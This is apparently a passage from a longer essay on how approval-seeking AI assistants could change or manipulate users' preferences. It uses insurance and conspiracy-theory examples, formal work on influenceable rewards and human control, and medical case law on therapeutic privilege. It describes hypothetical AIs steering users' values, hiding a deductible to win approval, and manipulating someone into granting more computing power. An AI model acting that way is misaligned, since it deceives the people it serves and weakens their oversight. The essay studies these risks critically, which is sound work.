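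Armstrong thinks an AI could plausibly learn to avoid clear examples of bad behavior, such as threats, emotional abuse and slanted information. But this would be pointless if the AI could convince anyone of anything in a gentle, enjoyable hour of conversation without these methods. The AI systems in the political experiments were far less persuasive than that, and much of their advantage over human experts depended on long, rapid replies, which developers can limit.

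It may be easier to define explanation and allow only that than to define manipulation and ban it. In computer security, accepting only what is on an approved list is usually safer than rejecting only what is on a banned one, and one of Armstrong's critics suggested treating explanation the same way. Armstrong agreed that explanation can probably be defined, but wasn't confident that anyone could define it in a way that excludes manipulation. The choice between A and B shows the difficulty, because each of the four results was good information and only the selection was misleading. An approved list would have to cover the whole explanation, for example by requiring comparable evidence about every option.

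A developer could realistically set a fixed format for requests to approve an action. Every request would cover the five things worth understanding about the action, from its effect to how to stop it, in the same order. The order would still influence people, but an assistant couldn't rearrange it to win approval for a plan it favored. The assistant would still choose the wording and which alternatives to list, and the format wouldn't govern its answers to follow-up questions.

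## Explanations that change what a person wants

A fixed format for approval requests can make an assistant mention the $7,000 deductible, but it does much less to control a long conversation about how much the user should mind a large bill. If that conversation changes what the user wants, we can't judge their approval just by asking whether they got what they wanted, because the answer depends on whether we mean what they wanted before the conversation or after it.

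### Means and ends

People often want something only as a means to something else. Suppose the user wants above all to avoid a large medical bill, and the assistant mentions that the user's employer reimburses any deductible above $1,000. The user now wants the cheaper policy, since it offers nearly the same protection for less money. If they then learn that the employer ended the scheme last year, they should prefer the old policy again. People don't always drop a conclusion when they lose the reason for it, but it is at least clear what should change this user's mind.

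An hour's talk about the pleasures of spare cash may leave a user less bothered by large bills. No particular fact supports this new preference, so no correction would undo it. One way to distinguish this from a change that rests on a fact is to ask the user which statement, if it turned out to be false, would make them change back.

It won't always be clear whether an explanation has changed what a user believes or what they want. The user might say they mind large bills less because they remember coping well with an expensive car repair. That is partly a belief about how they would feel, and it could be wrong. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that the usual methods for learning people's preferences also pick up their beliefs, moods and biases, and they think separating all of these would be very hard. Kanwal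 and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, divide preferences themselves into layers, from passing urges and practical goals to a person's sense of identity and lasting values. An hour's conversation can presumably change an urge more easily than a value, but either could lead the user to click "approve".

### Two verdicts on the same switch

Suppose we score each insurance policy out of 10 for security and for savings, and the old policy gets 10 for security and 2 for savings. Before the conversation, the user gives security a weight of 0.8 and savings a weight of 0.2, so keeping the old policy scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4. After the conversation, the weights are 0.3 for security and 0.7 for savings.

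| Option | Security | Savings | Total with the earlier weights | Total with the later weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old policy | 10 | 2 | 8.4 | 4.4 |
| Switch | 3 | 9 | 4.2 | 7.2 |

Judged by the earlier weights, approving the switch is a mistake that leaves the user 4.2 points worse off, but by the later weights it leaves the user 2.8 points better off. The user may know every relevant fact about both policies and still be unable to say which verdict is right. The conversation can cause this reversal without changing the user much. The two policies tie when security and savings have equal weight, so the user's choice flips as soon as the weight on security falls below 0.5.

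A new fact, by contrast, changes the scores but not the weights. If the employer's scheme raises the security of switching from 3 to 9, switching gets 9.0 under the earlier weights and beats keeping the old policy. If the scheme no longer exists, the security score returns to 3 and the old policy wins again.

### When an AI can change how people judge it

Developers usually train an AI system to maximize a single reward function, a rule that scores what the system does. Carroll and colleagues replace this with a family of reward functions, R<sub>θ</sub>, where θ is the person's "cognitive state", meaning everything in their mind that affects how they evaluate what the AI does. In the insurance example, θ is the pair of weights. Each action by the AI can change both the world and θ, so the AI can alter the standard by which the person judges it. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively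 ambiguous when no plan is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

In one example, an AI can either do nothing or show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. At present he doesn't want to see them, even if he were to become a believer. As a believer, he would want to see them always.

| What the AI does | Judged by Bob's present preferences | Judged by a believer's preferences |
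|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Shows him conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

Suppose developers train the AI to maximize Bob's satisfaction at each moment, judged by what he wants at that moment. Over three steps, doing nothing scores 30 points in total. Showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 at the first step and 100 at each of the next two, for a total of 100. The AI therefore scores higher by getting him to want conspiracy theories, even though the total would be −300 by his original preferences.

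Carroll and colleagues give a second example, with exactly the same numbers, that challenges the view that only Bob's original preferences should count. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to bother her. If it nudges her into exercising anyway, she becomes energetic and is glad of the nudges. Many people would excuse the trainer but condemn the AI that converted Bob. Since the two cases are mathematically identical, any justification for treating them differently must come from something outside the mathematics.

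The insurance example shows that the choice of reward matters a great deal. An assistant that maximized the user's eventual satisfaction would have no reason to shift the weights to 0.3 and 0.7, because the user would end up with 7.2 points when they could have had 8.4 by keeping both their policy and their priorities. Shifting the weights would pay only if savings came to count for more than 0.9. An assistant that earned its reward from approvals would benefit much sooner, once savings counted for more than 0.5. (This treats a point under one set of weights as worth the same as a point under the other, which is debatable.)

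Developers could also train an AI to consider only the next step, so that it gains nothing from gradually influencing a user over months. Carroll and colleagues find that this removes some incentives to influence people but not all of them. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks immediately and loses people's trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead has more reason to use it. The same problem arises when an AI seeks a user's approval, because a single message can be enough to get it.

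### What the user would have wanted anyway

One possible standard is what the user would have wanted had the AI done nothing. Carroll and colleagues use this comparison to define influence. An AI influences a person if the likely course of their preferences differs from what it would have been without the AI. By this standard, assuming nothing else would have changed the user's earlier weights, we should judge the switch by those weights, and the user should have kept the old policy.

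But preferences that an AI has left alone aren't necessarily better. People use tutors and therapists partly because they want to change, and an AI in either role would fail this standard by doing its job well. The user's fear of large bills might also come from an alarming advertisement they saw last week, and an assistant that had to let preferences develop as they would have without it couldn't help the user reconsider that fear. It is also unclear what "doing nothing" means for an assistant that someone consults every day. It could mean staying silent for one reply or never having existed, and the user might have quite different priorities in the two cases.

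### What the user would want on reflection

Another possible standard is what the user would want after ideal reflection, with all the facts, plenty of time and no errors in reasoning. Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler include something like this in their test for nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that make people more likely to pick one option without removing the others. A nudge passes if the person would be glad of it when looking back under ideal conditions.

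Nobody can put a user in those conditions, so the assistant has to guess the result. A deeper difficulty is deciding which habits of thought the ideal conditions should remove. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) discusses someone who pays £140 a month into a pension but would pay £200 if nudged. They would rather stay at £140, because they care much less about their retired self than about their present self. If caring less about their retired self is irrational, reflection would remove it and they would welcome the nudge, but if it is only a preference, they might not. Economists and philosophers disagree about which it is.

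Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, add that the demand for calm reflection is itself a preference about preferences. Some people may feel that their true wants emerge when they are emotional. If we count the insurance user's fear of a large bill as a bias, the later weights may be closer to the ideal, but if the fear expresses how much they value security, the earlier ones are. An assistant seeking approval could choose whichever account of rationality favored the switch.

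### What the user agreed to beforehand

A more practical standard is what the user agreed to before the conversation. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant refuses, it puts her earlier wishes above her current ones. If she has only given in to a craving, refusing may be what she wanted the assistant to do. If her health has improved or she has reconsidered how she wants to live, the assistant is holding her to a decision she has good reason to abandon.

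An AI that serves someone's original preferences may still change them. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him to write. Once he becomes a poet, he hates it, but according to his original preferences, the AI should keep encouraging him.

It may work better for people to agree to a kind of influence than to a result. Franklin and colleagues call preferences about how one's preferences form "preference-change preferences." A user might welcome arguments about whether they worry too much, but not frightening stories or endless repetition. The agreement would have to be fairly specific, and people can't foresee every method an AI might use. Still, this approach gives a sensible answer in the insurance example, where the user asked for help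 cutting costs, not to be talked out of caring about security.

### What the user endorses afterwards

Thaler and Sunstein's test also relies on what people endorse after the nudge. This often makes sense. Someone who reluctantly goes for a run may be glad later, which is some evidence that running was a good idea.

But an influence can cause people to endorse it. Pettigrew imagines a man who prefers to remain child-free until the government nudges him into adopting. He bonds with the child and is sincerely glad of the nudge, so it passes by his own judgment, even though it changed the values he uses to judge it. The insurance switch passes in the same way, because the user now prefers it by 7.2 to 4.4. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, recognizes that people would sometimes be content with the results of either of two nudges, or that the nudge itself may produce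 their later preferences. Ordinary choices can have a similar but milder effect. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people valued an option more after choosing it and the rejected option less, most often when their original preferences were weak or uncertain.

Asking the user both before and after the explanation is an obvious improvement. Carroll and colleagues propose a general version, in which an AI's plan is acceptable only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. The insurance switch fails this test because, by the earlier weights, it scores 4.2 and the old policy scores 8.4. If the assistant found a third policy that scored 9 for security and 7 for savings, that policy would score 8.6 by the earlier weights and 7.6 by the later ones, beating both other policies under either set. The user could approve it without deciding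 which set of weights was right.

Often, only doing nothing satisfies this rule. It would protect Bob from the conspiracy theories, but it would also stop the trainer from getting Diana off the couch. Pettigrew's approach is more flexible because it takes a weighted average of the values a person has at different times. If the user's earlier and later preferences count equally, keeping the old policy scores (8.4 + 4.4) / 2 = 6.4 and switching scores (4.2 + 7.2) / 2 = 5.7. Switching wins only if the later preferences count for more than 60 percent. Carroll and colleagues object that it is unclear how to choose these weights, and an assistant seeking approval would have an obvious reason to favor the later preferences.

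When a user can't reverse an approval, the best default seems to be requiring their agreement both before and after the explanation. If the user's new priorities last, they can usually switch policies next month and lose only a little of the saving. But if they switch now and their earlier priorities return, the family can't buy the old policy back. The rule is harder to defend when waiting would do more harm, or when the person came for help in changing.

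### Choices that change the chooser

Some choices change a person's values however an assistant explains them. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls the experiences that follow from such choices transformative. *Transformative Experience*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes two kinds of transformation in Paul's work. Tasting durian for the first time is epistemically transformative, because you can't know what it is like until you try it. Becoming a parent is also personally transformative, because it changes what you care about most. A review of Paul's book, *Transformative Experience*, reports that Paul considers the problem "doubly serious" because you don't know in advance how much you would value the experience, and having it can change the preferences by which you would value it.

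An assistant can tell someone who is thinking of adopting a child what adoption costs, how much time it takes and what other parents report, but even better disclosure doesn't settle whether to count the preferences they have now or the ones they would have as a parent. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, accept that asking people to judge for themselves gives no unique answer here, because people might be happy either way. Paul and Sunstein suggest that some independent measure of welfare might decide the matter, though comparing such different lives also raises serious questions.

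The assistant can at least avoid treating a person's future gladness about a choice as proof that the choice is right. In a case that Pettigrew develops from work by the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer around the age of forty. Waiting three months would remove that risk. If she conceives now, she will probably love that particular child so much that she is glad she didn't wait. Her future gladness is plainly a bad reason not to wait. "Most parents are glad they did it" is a better reason to adopt than Deborah has to conceive now, but it also doesn't show that adopting is the better choice, because people who stay child-free may be just as glad.

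Other people have no settled preferences for an explanation to change. The essay *nudges and incomplete preferences* (2022) uses the term "formative autonomy" for what people exercise when they decide how to weigh their values or what kind of person to be. A nudge towards a legal career might cause someone to drift into it without exercising that autonomy. Similarly, on a smaller scale, an insurance user may never have thought about how much security matters to them. An assistant that opens with the $2,520 saving may be creating that user's weights, and because the user had none before, a before-and-after comparison won't reveal this.

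### Legitimate and illegitimate change

If we can't judge whether a change was acceptable from the preferences themselves, we may be able to judge it by how it happened. Nora Ammann, a researcher who works on AI and changing values, argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023) that people can change their values legitimately or illegitimately, and that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. An assistant can therefore also do harm by keeping people as they are. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns a user's present preferences and serves them faithfully, including his attachment to unhealthy patterns of thought that he would otherwise have come to question.

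Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. The first suspects it has some value, spends weeks listening and gradually learns to enjoy it. The second joins a cult that instils a love of jazz with drugs and psychological pressure. Both end up with the same taste, but only the first directed the change and could have stopped it at any point. The third picks up the taste from a recommendation system, which Ammann counts as a borderline case. This person didn't set out to change, and the system may have exploited a weakness for compulsive viewing, but nobody coerced them.

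Franklin and colleagues similarly separate permissible preference change from manipulation. They discuss the view that subliminal methods are wrong because the person can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preference. This suggests that the insurance user should be able to explain how they came to care more about spare cash. "I realized I was spending more on avoiding worry than I spend on my children" is a good answer. "I don't know, it just seems silly to worry now" is less reassuring, though people can't always explain preferences they formed on their own.

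The ability to stop may not be enough, because someone whose preferences have changed may no longer want to. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, offer a formal definition that partly addresses this problem. They define a person as vigilant if, given what the person knows, he or she tells the AI to shut down whenever letting it continue would be worse for him or her than stopping it. The AI must keep the person vigilant, obey the instruction, and shut down without causing harm. An assistant that kept a user from objecting by hiding the deductible would violate the first requirement.

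But Carey and Everitt acknowledge that their definition allows an AI to influence a person's mood and preferences if it does enough good to compensate. For example, an AI could cure cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. The definition also relies on what is worse for the person, and in the insurance example the answer depends on which of the two sets of weights is used. The definition is more useful for keeping a user able to refuse than for deciding whether the assistant has improperly changed what they want.

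An assistant could help the user notice the change by asking about their priorities at the start and repeating them before an irreversible step. It might say, "You told me that avoiding a large bill mattered most to you, but now you seem to care more about the saving. What changed?" It could then wait a few days before cancelling the old policy. Changes in political opinion after a persuasive conversation mostly wear off within months, and some changes in priorities may fade too, perhaps faster. Waiting prevents a mistake if the user's old priorities return. But new priorities that last are only weak evidence that the change was legitimate, since a love of jazz instilled by a cult may also last for years.

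## Withholding information for the person's own good

An assistant that waits a few days before cancelling a policy can still tell the user everything it knows in the meantime. Doctors have sometimes gone further and kept a risk from a patient because they thought hearing about it would do harm. Courts in several countries allow this, under a doctrine called therapeutic privilege, if the information itself would seriously harm the patient. But a doctor who fears that the patient will refuse treatment can easily describe this as a fear for the patient's health.

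### Three judgments

William Spence, the surgeon in *Canterbury v. Spence*, gave both reasons. He testified that telling patients about the 1 percent risk of paralysis might deter them from surgery they needed, and might upset them so much that the operation failed. When the patient's mother had asked whether the operation was serious, Spence had told her it was no more serious than any other.

The court accepted only the second reason as a possible excuse. It said a doctor may withhold a risk from a patient who would become so ill or distraught on hearing it that they couldn't decide rationally, treatment would become harder, or they would suffer psychological damage. But the court wanted strict limits on this privilege, which might otherwise "devour the disclosure rule itself", and it didn't let doctors stay silent merely because a patient might refuse the treatment if told. The doctor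 had to produce evidence for the privilege, and might still have to tell a close relative. Spence had no evidence that Jerry Canterbury was especially fragile, and no apparent reason for not telling his mother. The court ordered a new trial, which Canterbury lost.

The UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) made the same distinction. Nadine Montgomery was small and had diabetes, which tends to make babies larger, especially around the shoulders. She had a 9 to 10 percent risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, didn't mention this, even though Montgomery had worried more than once about the baby's size. McLellan thought the chance of a grave injury was very small, and believed that if she raised it "everyone would ask for a caesarean section", which she considered bad for mothers. The baby's shoulders did get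 stuck, his umbilical cord was compressed for up to 12 minutes, and he has cerebral palsy.

The judges agreed that a doctor may withhold a risk if disclosing it "would be seriously detrimental to the patient's health". They added that doctors must not use this exception to stop patients from making choices the doctors think are bad for them. McLellan had kept quiet because her patients would have chosen differently, so she couldn't rely on the exception. She should have told Montgomery about the risk and explained why she preferred a vaginal birth.

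By withholding the risk from Montgomery, McLellan also removed a safeguard against her own mistakes. She had decided to offer Montgomery a caesarean if the baby was likely to weigh more than 4 kilograms. She estimated 3.9 kilograms, but for a date five days before the planned birth. She later admitted that the estimate for the planned date would have been over 4 kilograms. Montgomery didn't know about this threshold, but if she had known the risk, she would have asked for a caesarean anyway, and her son would have been born uninjured.

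The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Hii Chii Kok v Ooi Peng Jin London Lucien and another* (2017) goes further than either of these. A scan of Clement Hii had shown two bright spots in his pancreas. His doctors thought these were probably tumors, but told him that they might be a build-up of normal cells and that he could wait six months for another scan. He chose surgery, which caused life-threatening complications, and he turned out to have no pancreatic tumors. Hii sued and lost. His doctors had told him about the uncertainty, so the case didn't depend on therapeutic privilege, but the judges discussed the privilege as part of a new test for medical advice.

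The judges held that the privilege covers patients whom the information would seriously harm, physically or mentally. It may also cover legally capable patients whose ability to decide is noticeably impaired, such as some elderly people who are "easily frightened out of having even relatively safe treatments". For these patients, a court would consider the treatment's benefit, how low its risk was, and how likely the patient was, even with suitable assistance, to refuse because the impairment had led them to misunderstand. The judges repeated the British warning against abuse. But this part of the privilege exists to prevent patients from refusing treatment, and the American and British courts had ruled that out as a reason for withholding information.

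Koh writes in *The Trojan Horse of Therapeutic Privilege in Hii Chii Kok* that commentators hailed the judgment as the end of the "doctors know best" era, though the paper's title suggests a less favourable view of the exception. Singapore's parliament has since replaced the court's general test for medical advice with one that gives more weight to respected medical opinion. The new test took effect in July 2022.

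### Where the exception stands now

British law still recognizes the exception as the *Montgomery* judges described it. They quote a passage in which Australia's High Court allowed an exception where full information might harm "an unusually nervous, disturbed or volatile patient". American courts have extended the exception to cover physical as well as psychological harm.

Canada's position is less clear. In 1980 its Supreme Court wrote that a doctor might be justified in withholding facts from a patient who, for emotional reasons, was "unable to cope" with them. A year later, Ontario's Court of Appeal summarized this as covering a patient's "apprehension and reluctance" to have the operation, which is close to the ground that *Canterbury* excluded. Several later courts copied the summary. *A Critique of Canadian Jurisprudence on the Therapeutic Privilege Exception* (Hadskis, 2018) found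 ten cases since 1980 that mentioned the exception. It excused the doctor in two and didn't apply to the facts in seven. In the remaining case, the judge denied that Canadian law contained the exception.

The American Medical Association (AMA) has rejected the privilege in its code of ethics. Its members adopted the new policy in June 2006, as O'Reilly (2006) reported in *AMA: Doctors must tell patients the whole story*. Under the code, withholding information without the patient's knowledge or consent is now "ethically unacceptable", except in an emergency when the patient can't make an informed decision. Even then, the AMA expects the doctor to pass the information on afterwards. The code is separate from the law, so an American doctor could still win in court by relying on the privilege.

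The code does let doctors give bad news in stages. *AMA rejects therapeutic privilege, advises giving patients full story* quotes its advice to judge how much a patient can take in at one time and leave the rest for later. Under the AMA's *Withholding information from patients* (2022), a doctor who delays disclosure must monitor the patient and follow a definite plan for telling them everything. The doctor should also consult the family, colleagues or an ethics committee about whether delay would do more good than harm.

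### Harm from the information or from the choice

The phrase "seriously detrimental to the patient's health" doesn't quite separate Spence's two reasons for withholding a risk, which are that hearing about it would itself harm the patient and that the patient might refuse treatment. If a patient hears the risks of a life-saving operation, refuses it and dies, disclosure has contributed to a very serious harm. A more exact test is to imagine that the patient hears about the risk and accepts the treatment anyway. If hearing about it would still do serious harm, the information itself is harmful. If it wouldn't, the doctor's only reason for withholding the risk was fear of a refusal.

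Suppose a psychiatrist wants to prescribe a drug to a watchmaker who recently tried to kill himself. The drug occasionally causes a permanent tremor, and the psychiatrist has good evidence that hearing this now would lead to another attempt. The watchmaker might agree to take the drug and still kill himself, so the information passes the test. (The harm does depend on a decision of his, but not on the one that the psychiatrist is asking him to make.)

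Saying nothing is a poor solution even here, because the fact most likely to harm him is also the most relevant to his choice. The psychiatrist should first look for a drug without this risk, or keep him safe until he can bear to hear about it. If he is too ill to understand the decision, the psychiatrist should not rely on privilege. Hadskis explains that in Canada the doctor must then get consent from whoever has legal authority to decide for him.

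A more common problem is the anxious patient who will lose a night's sleep if her surgeon mentions a small risk of infection. She will suffer whether or not she accepts the operation, but not seriously. Hadskis would allow a surgeon to withhold a risk only where there was a significant likelihood of substantial and prolonged harm, a threshold adapted from a Supreme Court case about access to medical records. Fear before an operation is ordinary, and Hadskis cites studies in which discussing the risks sometimes reduced it. A patient with a severe panic disorder might meet the threshold, but the surgeon would need evidence about that particular patient.

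A man might refuse a very good heart operation if he heard that it carried a 2 percent risk of stroke. The information could harm him only by leading him to refuse, so the exception doesn't apply, however much he needs the operation. The surgeon can strongly recommend it and ask what worries him about a stroke. If he thinks 2 percent means an even chance, the surgeon should correct him. Only the Singapore judgment might permit withholding the risk, and only if an impairment caused a misunderstanding that suitable help couldn't remove.

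### The nocebo effect

The best argument for withholding information comes from the nocebo effect, in which people develop a harmful symptom because they expect it. Doctors have long suspected something like this. The UK Supreme Court cites ancient Hippocratic writings that advised doctors to tell patients nothing about their condition, since many had "taken a turn for the worse" after hearing about it.

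In a 2007 study, Nicola Mondaini and colleagues gave finasteride to 120 men with enlarged prostates without telling them which drug it was. They told a randomly chosen half that it could cause sexual problems, though uncommonly. Among those who completed the year-long study, 43.6 percent of the men who were warned reported such problems, compared with 15.3 percent of the others. The warning may not have caused all of the extra problems, because it may only have made some men more likely to notice or mention a problem.

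Martin Myers and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 1987, in a Canadian trial of aspirin and another drug for 555 people with unstable angina. The consent forms at two of the three centers mentioned possible stomach and bowel side effects. At those centers, about six times as many patients withdrew because of minor complaints of this kind, although ulcers and bleeding were about equally common with either form. Withdrawing could be harmful, since aspirin roughly halved the rate of heart attacks and cardiac deaths in the trial. But the researchers had not assigned the forms at random, so other differences between the centers may have contributed.

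A newer British trial, SAMSON, followed 60 people who had given up statins because of side effects. Over a year, they took a statin in some months, a placebo in others and nothing in the rest, in random order. The results, published in 2020, gave average symptom scores out of 100 of 16.3 with the statin, 15.4 with the placebo and 8.0 with no tablets. Almost nine-tenths of the extra symptoms therefore also occurred with the placebo:

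(15.4 − 8.0) / (16.3 − 8.0) ≈ 0.89

SAMSON didn't vary what people heard about side effects, so it can't show that warnings caused these symptoms. But it does suggest an alternative to withholding information. The researchers showed participants their own results, and six months after the trial half of them were taking statins again. Learning about the nocebo effect probably helped some of them restart.

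Therapeutic privilege is a poor fit for nocebo symptoms. Fear that a patient will refuse treatment does not justify invoking the privilege, but nocebo symptoms can harm a patient who accepts it. Even so, most are too mild to count as serious harm, and they could affect almost anyone, whereas the privilege depends on how a particular patient is likely to react. If doctors could withhold mention of any side effect that expectation might make worse, they could leave out a large share of ordinary side effects.

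In *Meyer Estate v Rogers*, a Canadian case from 1991, a radiologist deliberately didn't tell a patient that an injected dye carried a risk of death between 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 100,000. The patient had an allergic reaction to the dye and died. The radiologist was following the position of the Canadian Association of Radiologists, which held that such a warning could make patients anxious and so make a reaction more likely. Under this policy, radiologists didn't have to assess the individual patient, and no patient would have been warned. The judge refused to recognize a doctor's privilege to withhold information for the patient's own good. Hadskis finds this conclusion unpersuasive as a reading of Canadian law.

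Withholding information about side effects can also harm patients medically. In the finasteride study, about 15 percent of the uninformed men had sexual problems without knowing that the drug might be responsible. In ordinary care, a man in that position wouldn't know to ask his doctor about stopping it.

### Asking patients first

One compromise is to let patients decide how much they want to hear. The AMA's *Withholding Information from Patients* (2011) advises doctors to ask patients their preference, ideally before the information exists. The timing matters because "Would you like to know the result?" sounds ominous once the doctor has seen it. A patient who declines has agreed not to be told, so the doctor isn't secretly withholding anything.

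A doctor could adapt this to the nocebo effect by explaining that some mild side effects are more common in people who expect them, and asking whether the patient wants to hear about those or only about the dangerous ones. The patient then knows there are other side effects to ask about, but has no particular symptom to watch for. The doctor should still mention any side effect that would probably affect the patient's decision, as a loss of sexual function would for many men.

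In 2012, Rebecca Wells and Ted Kaptchuk proposed a different compromise, in which doctors vary what they disclose depending on the side effect, the patient and the diagnosis. This avoids awkward questions, but it again leaves the doctor to decide what the patient would rather not know.

Gentler wording can also help. In a 2010 study by Dirk Varelmann and colleagues, 140 women were about to get a local anesthetic injection before an epidural or spinal anesthetic. Some heard that it would feel like a big bee sting and would be the worst part. Others heard that it would numb the area and make them comfortable. The median pain rating was 5 out of 10 in the first group and 3 in the second.

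But wording that makes a side effect less likely may also make a treatment sound more attractive. A doctor could reduce this problem by giving the figures both ways while the patient is deciding and using the more reassuring wording only afterwards.

### Whether the exception swallows the rule

The judge in *Meyer Estate* feared that therapeutic privilege could "swallow" the duty to disclose. *Puranen v Thomson* (1987), one of the two Canadian cases in which this defence succeeded, makes the fear easier to understand. A very anxious woman was about to have a caesarean with an epidural, and had told her anesthetist that general anesthetics didn't "take" on her. He found no sign of this in her history. He didn't tell her that there was a 10 percent chance she would need a general anesthetic, or that about 1 woman in 1,000 who had one for a caesarean felt pain during the operation. The combined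 risk was about 1 in 10,000. She did need the general anesthetic, and during the operation she was in excruciating pain, believing she would die and unable to tell anyone.

The court excused the anesthetist for not disclosing the risk because it was remote, the woman was anxious and he hadn't wanted to frighten her. Hadskis objects that the court never asked how likely the information was to harm her, or how badly. The court also confused whether the risk was material with whether he was justified in withholding it. He didn't have to disclose a risk too remote to be material, so he needed no privilege to withhold it. If the risk was material, ordinary fear wasn't a good enough reason to hide it.

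Critics also doubt that doctors need the exception. Hadskis would allow it only as a last resort, when disclosure would be unsafe even if the patient had more time or a relative or mental health professional were present, and accepts that such a case might never arise. The exception affects even patients who were never at risk, because anyone who knows that doctors may withhold information has less reason to believe a doctor's reassurance.

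Defenders can reply that an exception may be worth keeping even for a case that comes up once in a career, because a doctor who honestly believes that hearing something will kill a patient shouldn't have to say it. The Singapore judges' concern about impaired patients also supports a broader defense. A patient treated as fully capable may refuse treatment because of a misunderstanding, while one declared incapable loses the whole decision. Withholding one frightening fact may seem less intrusive than either approach.

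Withholding information is less intrusive than finding a patient incapable, but it is hidden, so the patient can't challenge it as they could a finding of incapacity. That seems a good reason to reject the Singapore extension and keep the narrower exception. The narrower exception differs from the AMA's position mainly when a capable patient has to decide at once and the information would do grave harm in the meantime. In most other cases the doctor can delay disclosure.

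### Whether an AI assistant could claim the exception

Suppose the insurance assistant leaves out the $7,000 deductible because the user has often mentioned lying awake over money. If the user knew about the deductible and still approved the switch, they might lose some more sleep, which isn't serious harm. The omission would do more to secure the user's approval than to protect them from harm. McLellan stayed silent for much the same reason, and the exception doesn't cover it.

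The switch isn't urgent treatment either. Hadskis argues that therapeutic privilege shouldn't apply to elective procedures or to research not meant to treat the participant, and cites a 1965 Saskatchewan judgment that allowed no exceptions to disclosure in research. The judges reasoned that a researcher doesn't have to weigh the danger of leaving someone untreated. An agent about to change a policy or buy a plane ticket usually doesn't have to either, because it can leave things as they are.

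In a harder case, a user who has recently written about suicide asks the assistant to sort some hospital letters for an insurance claim, and one letter suggests that the user's cancer has returned. Learning this could seriously harm the user whatever they decide about the claim, so the assistant needs to judge how dangerous it would be to mention it.

Courts have expected a lot of doctors who make this judgment. In *Pittman Estate v Bain* (1994), a family doctor learned that a patient had received blood contaminated with HIV but didn't tell him, partly because the patient was depressed. The patient died of HIV-related pneumonia, and his wife had caught the virus from him. The court rejected the doctor's claim of privilege because he hadn't done enough to establish that the patient couldn't cope with the news. An assistant may have read thousands of a user's messages, but it can't examine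 the user and may not know about a supportive sister or an appointment with a psychiatrist the next morning. It is also unlikely to know who else needs the information.

Even a good detector of vulnerable users would make many mistakes. Suppose some news would seriously harm 1 user in 1,000, and an assistant identifies 90 percent of these users while wrongly flagging 2 percent of the rest. Among 100,000 users, it would flag 90 of the 100 vulnerable ones and 1,998 others. If it withheld the news from everyone it flagged, then for each person it protected, about 22 others would miss information they could safely have heard. If it only asked the flagged users whether they wanted the news now, the same mistakes would do much less damage.

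Someone would also have to review the decision. *Canterbury* requires the doctor to justify silence in court, but a patient usually has to discover the silence first, and the patient in that case discovered it only after he was paralyzed. An assistant could at least keep an exact record of what it withheld, why, and when it planned to disclose it. But the user can't ask for a record they don't know about, and the developer may prefer not to look for mistakes. An independent clinician would be a better reviewer, but sending them the user's medical letters without asking would be a serious breach of privacy, as would telling a relative, which *Canterbury* suggests for patients who can't bear the news.

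These difficulties weigh much more heavily against omitting a fact than against delaying or softening it. In the case of the letters, the three would work as follows:

- To delay, the assistant could say that one letter contains important medical news, and offer to arrange a call with the user's doctor before they read it. This may worry the user, but they know that the letter exists and can open it at any time. The delay becomes an omission if the assistant never returns to the subject, or if the user misses a deadline for treatment in the meantime.
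- To soften the news, the assistant could explain that the letter recommends more tests and that the result isn't yet certain, if both are true. The user should still come away knowing that the cancer may have returned. If they think the letter is routine, the assistant has softened it too much.
- To omit the news, the assistant would summarize the other letters as though this one didn't exist. The user might then miss an appointment and would have no reason to look for the mistake.

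An assistant could also avoid bad news by not looking for it. McLellan decided against another scan of Montgomery's baby because the earlier ones were making Montgomery anxious. An assistant that stopped checking a family's medical bills because the totals upset the user would keep the user ignorant without hiding anything it knew.

Delaying information is safest when the agent also delays its own action. Therapeutic privilege lets a doctor go ahead with treatment while the patient doesn't know about a risk, which makes sense only if the treatment can't wait. If the insurance user is distressed at midnight, the assistant can wait until morning to explain what a long illness would cost, but it should also wait until then to ask for approval. If the user asks at midnight whether there is a catch, the assistant should tell them about the deductible then.

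## Which duties of disclosure carry over to AI assistants

An assistant that hides nothing still has to choose which facts to mention before it asks for approval. A health insurance policy can run to dozens of pages, and showing a user all of them wouldn't help the user decide. Doctors have the same problem, and courts have used three standards to determine what doctors must tell patients.

### Three standards for what to tell

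- Under the professional standard, doctors must tell patients what responsible doctors customarily tell them.
- Under the reasonable-person standard, they must tell patients what a reasonable person in the patient's position would want to know.
- Under the subjective standard, they must tell patients what this particular patient would want to know, however unusual the patient's concerns.

American states are split roughly evenly between the first two, and very few courts have adopted the third. An Australian case, *Rogers v Whitaker* (1992), shows how much can depend on the choice. Maree Whitaker was almost blind in her right eye, and a surgeon offered to operate on it. There was about a 1 in 14,000 chance that the operation would cause an inflammation that damaged her good eye. She asked him repeatedly about complications but never asked whether the operation could affect her good eye, and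 he didn't mention the risk. The inflammation occurred and left her almost totally blind.

Some respected surgeons said they wouldn't have mentioned the risk either, which would have been a good defense under the professional standard. The High Court rejected that defense and held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this patient would. The UK Supreme Court adopted much the same test in *Montgomery*.

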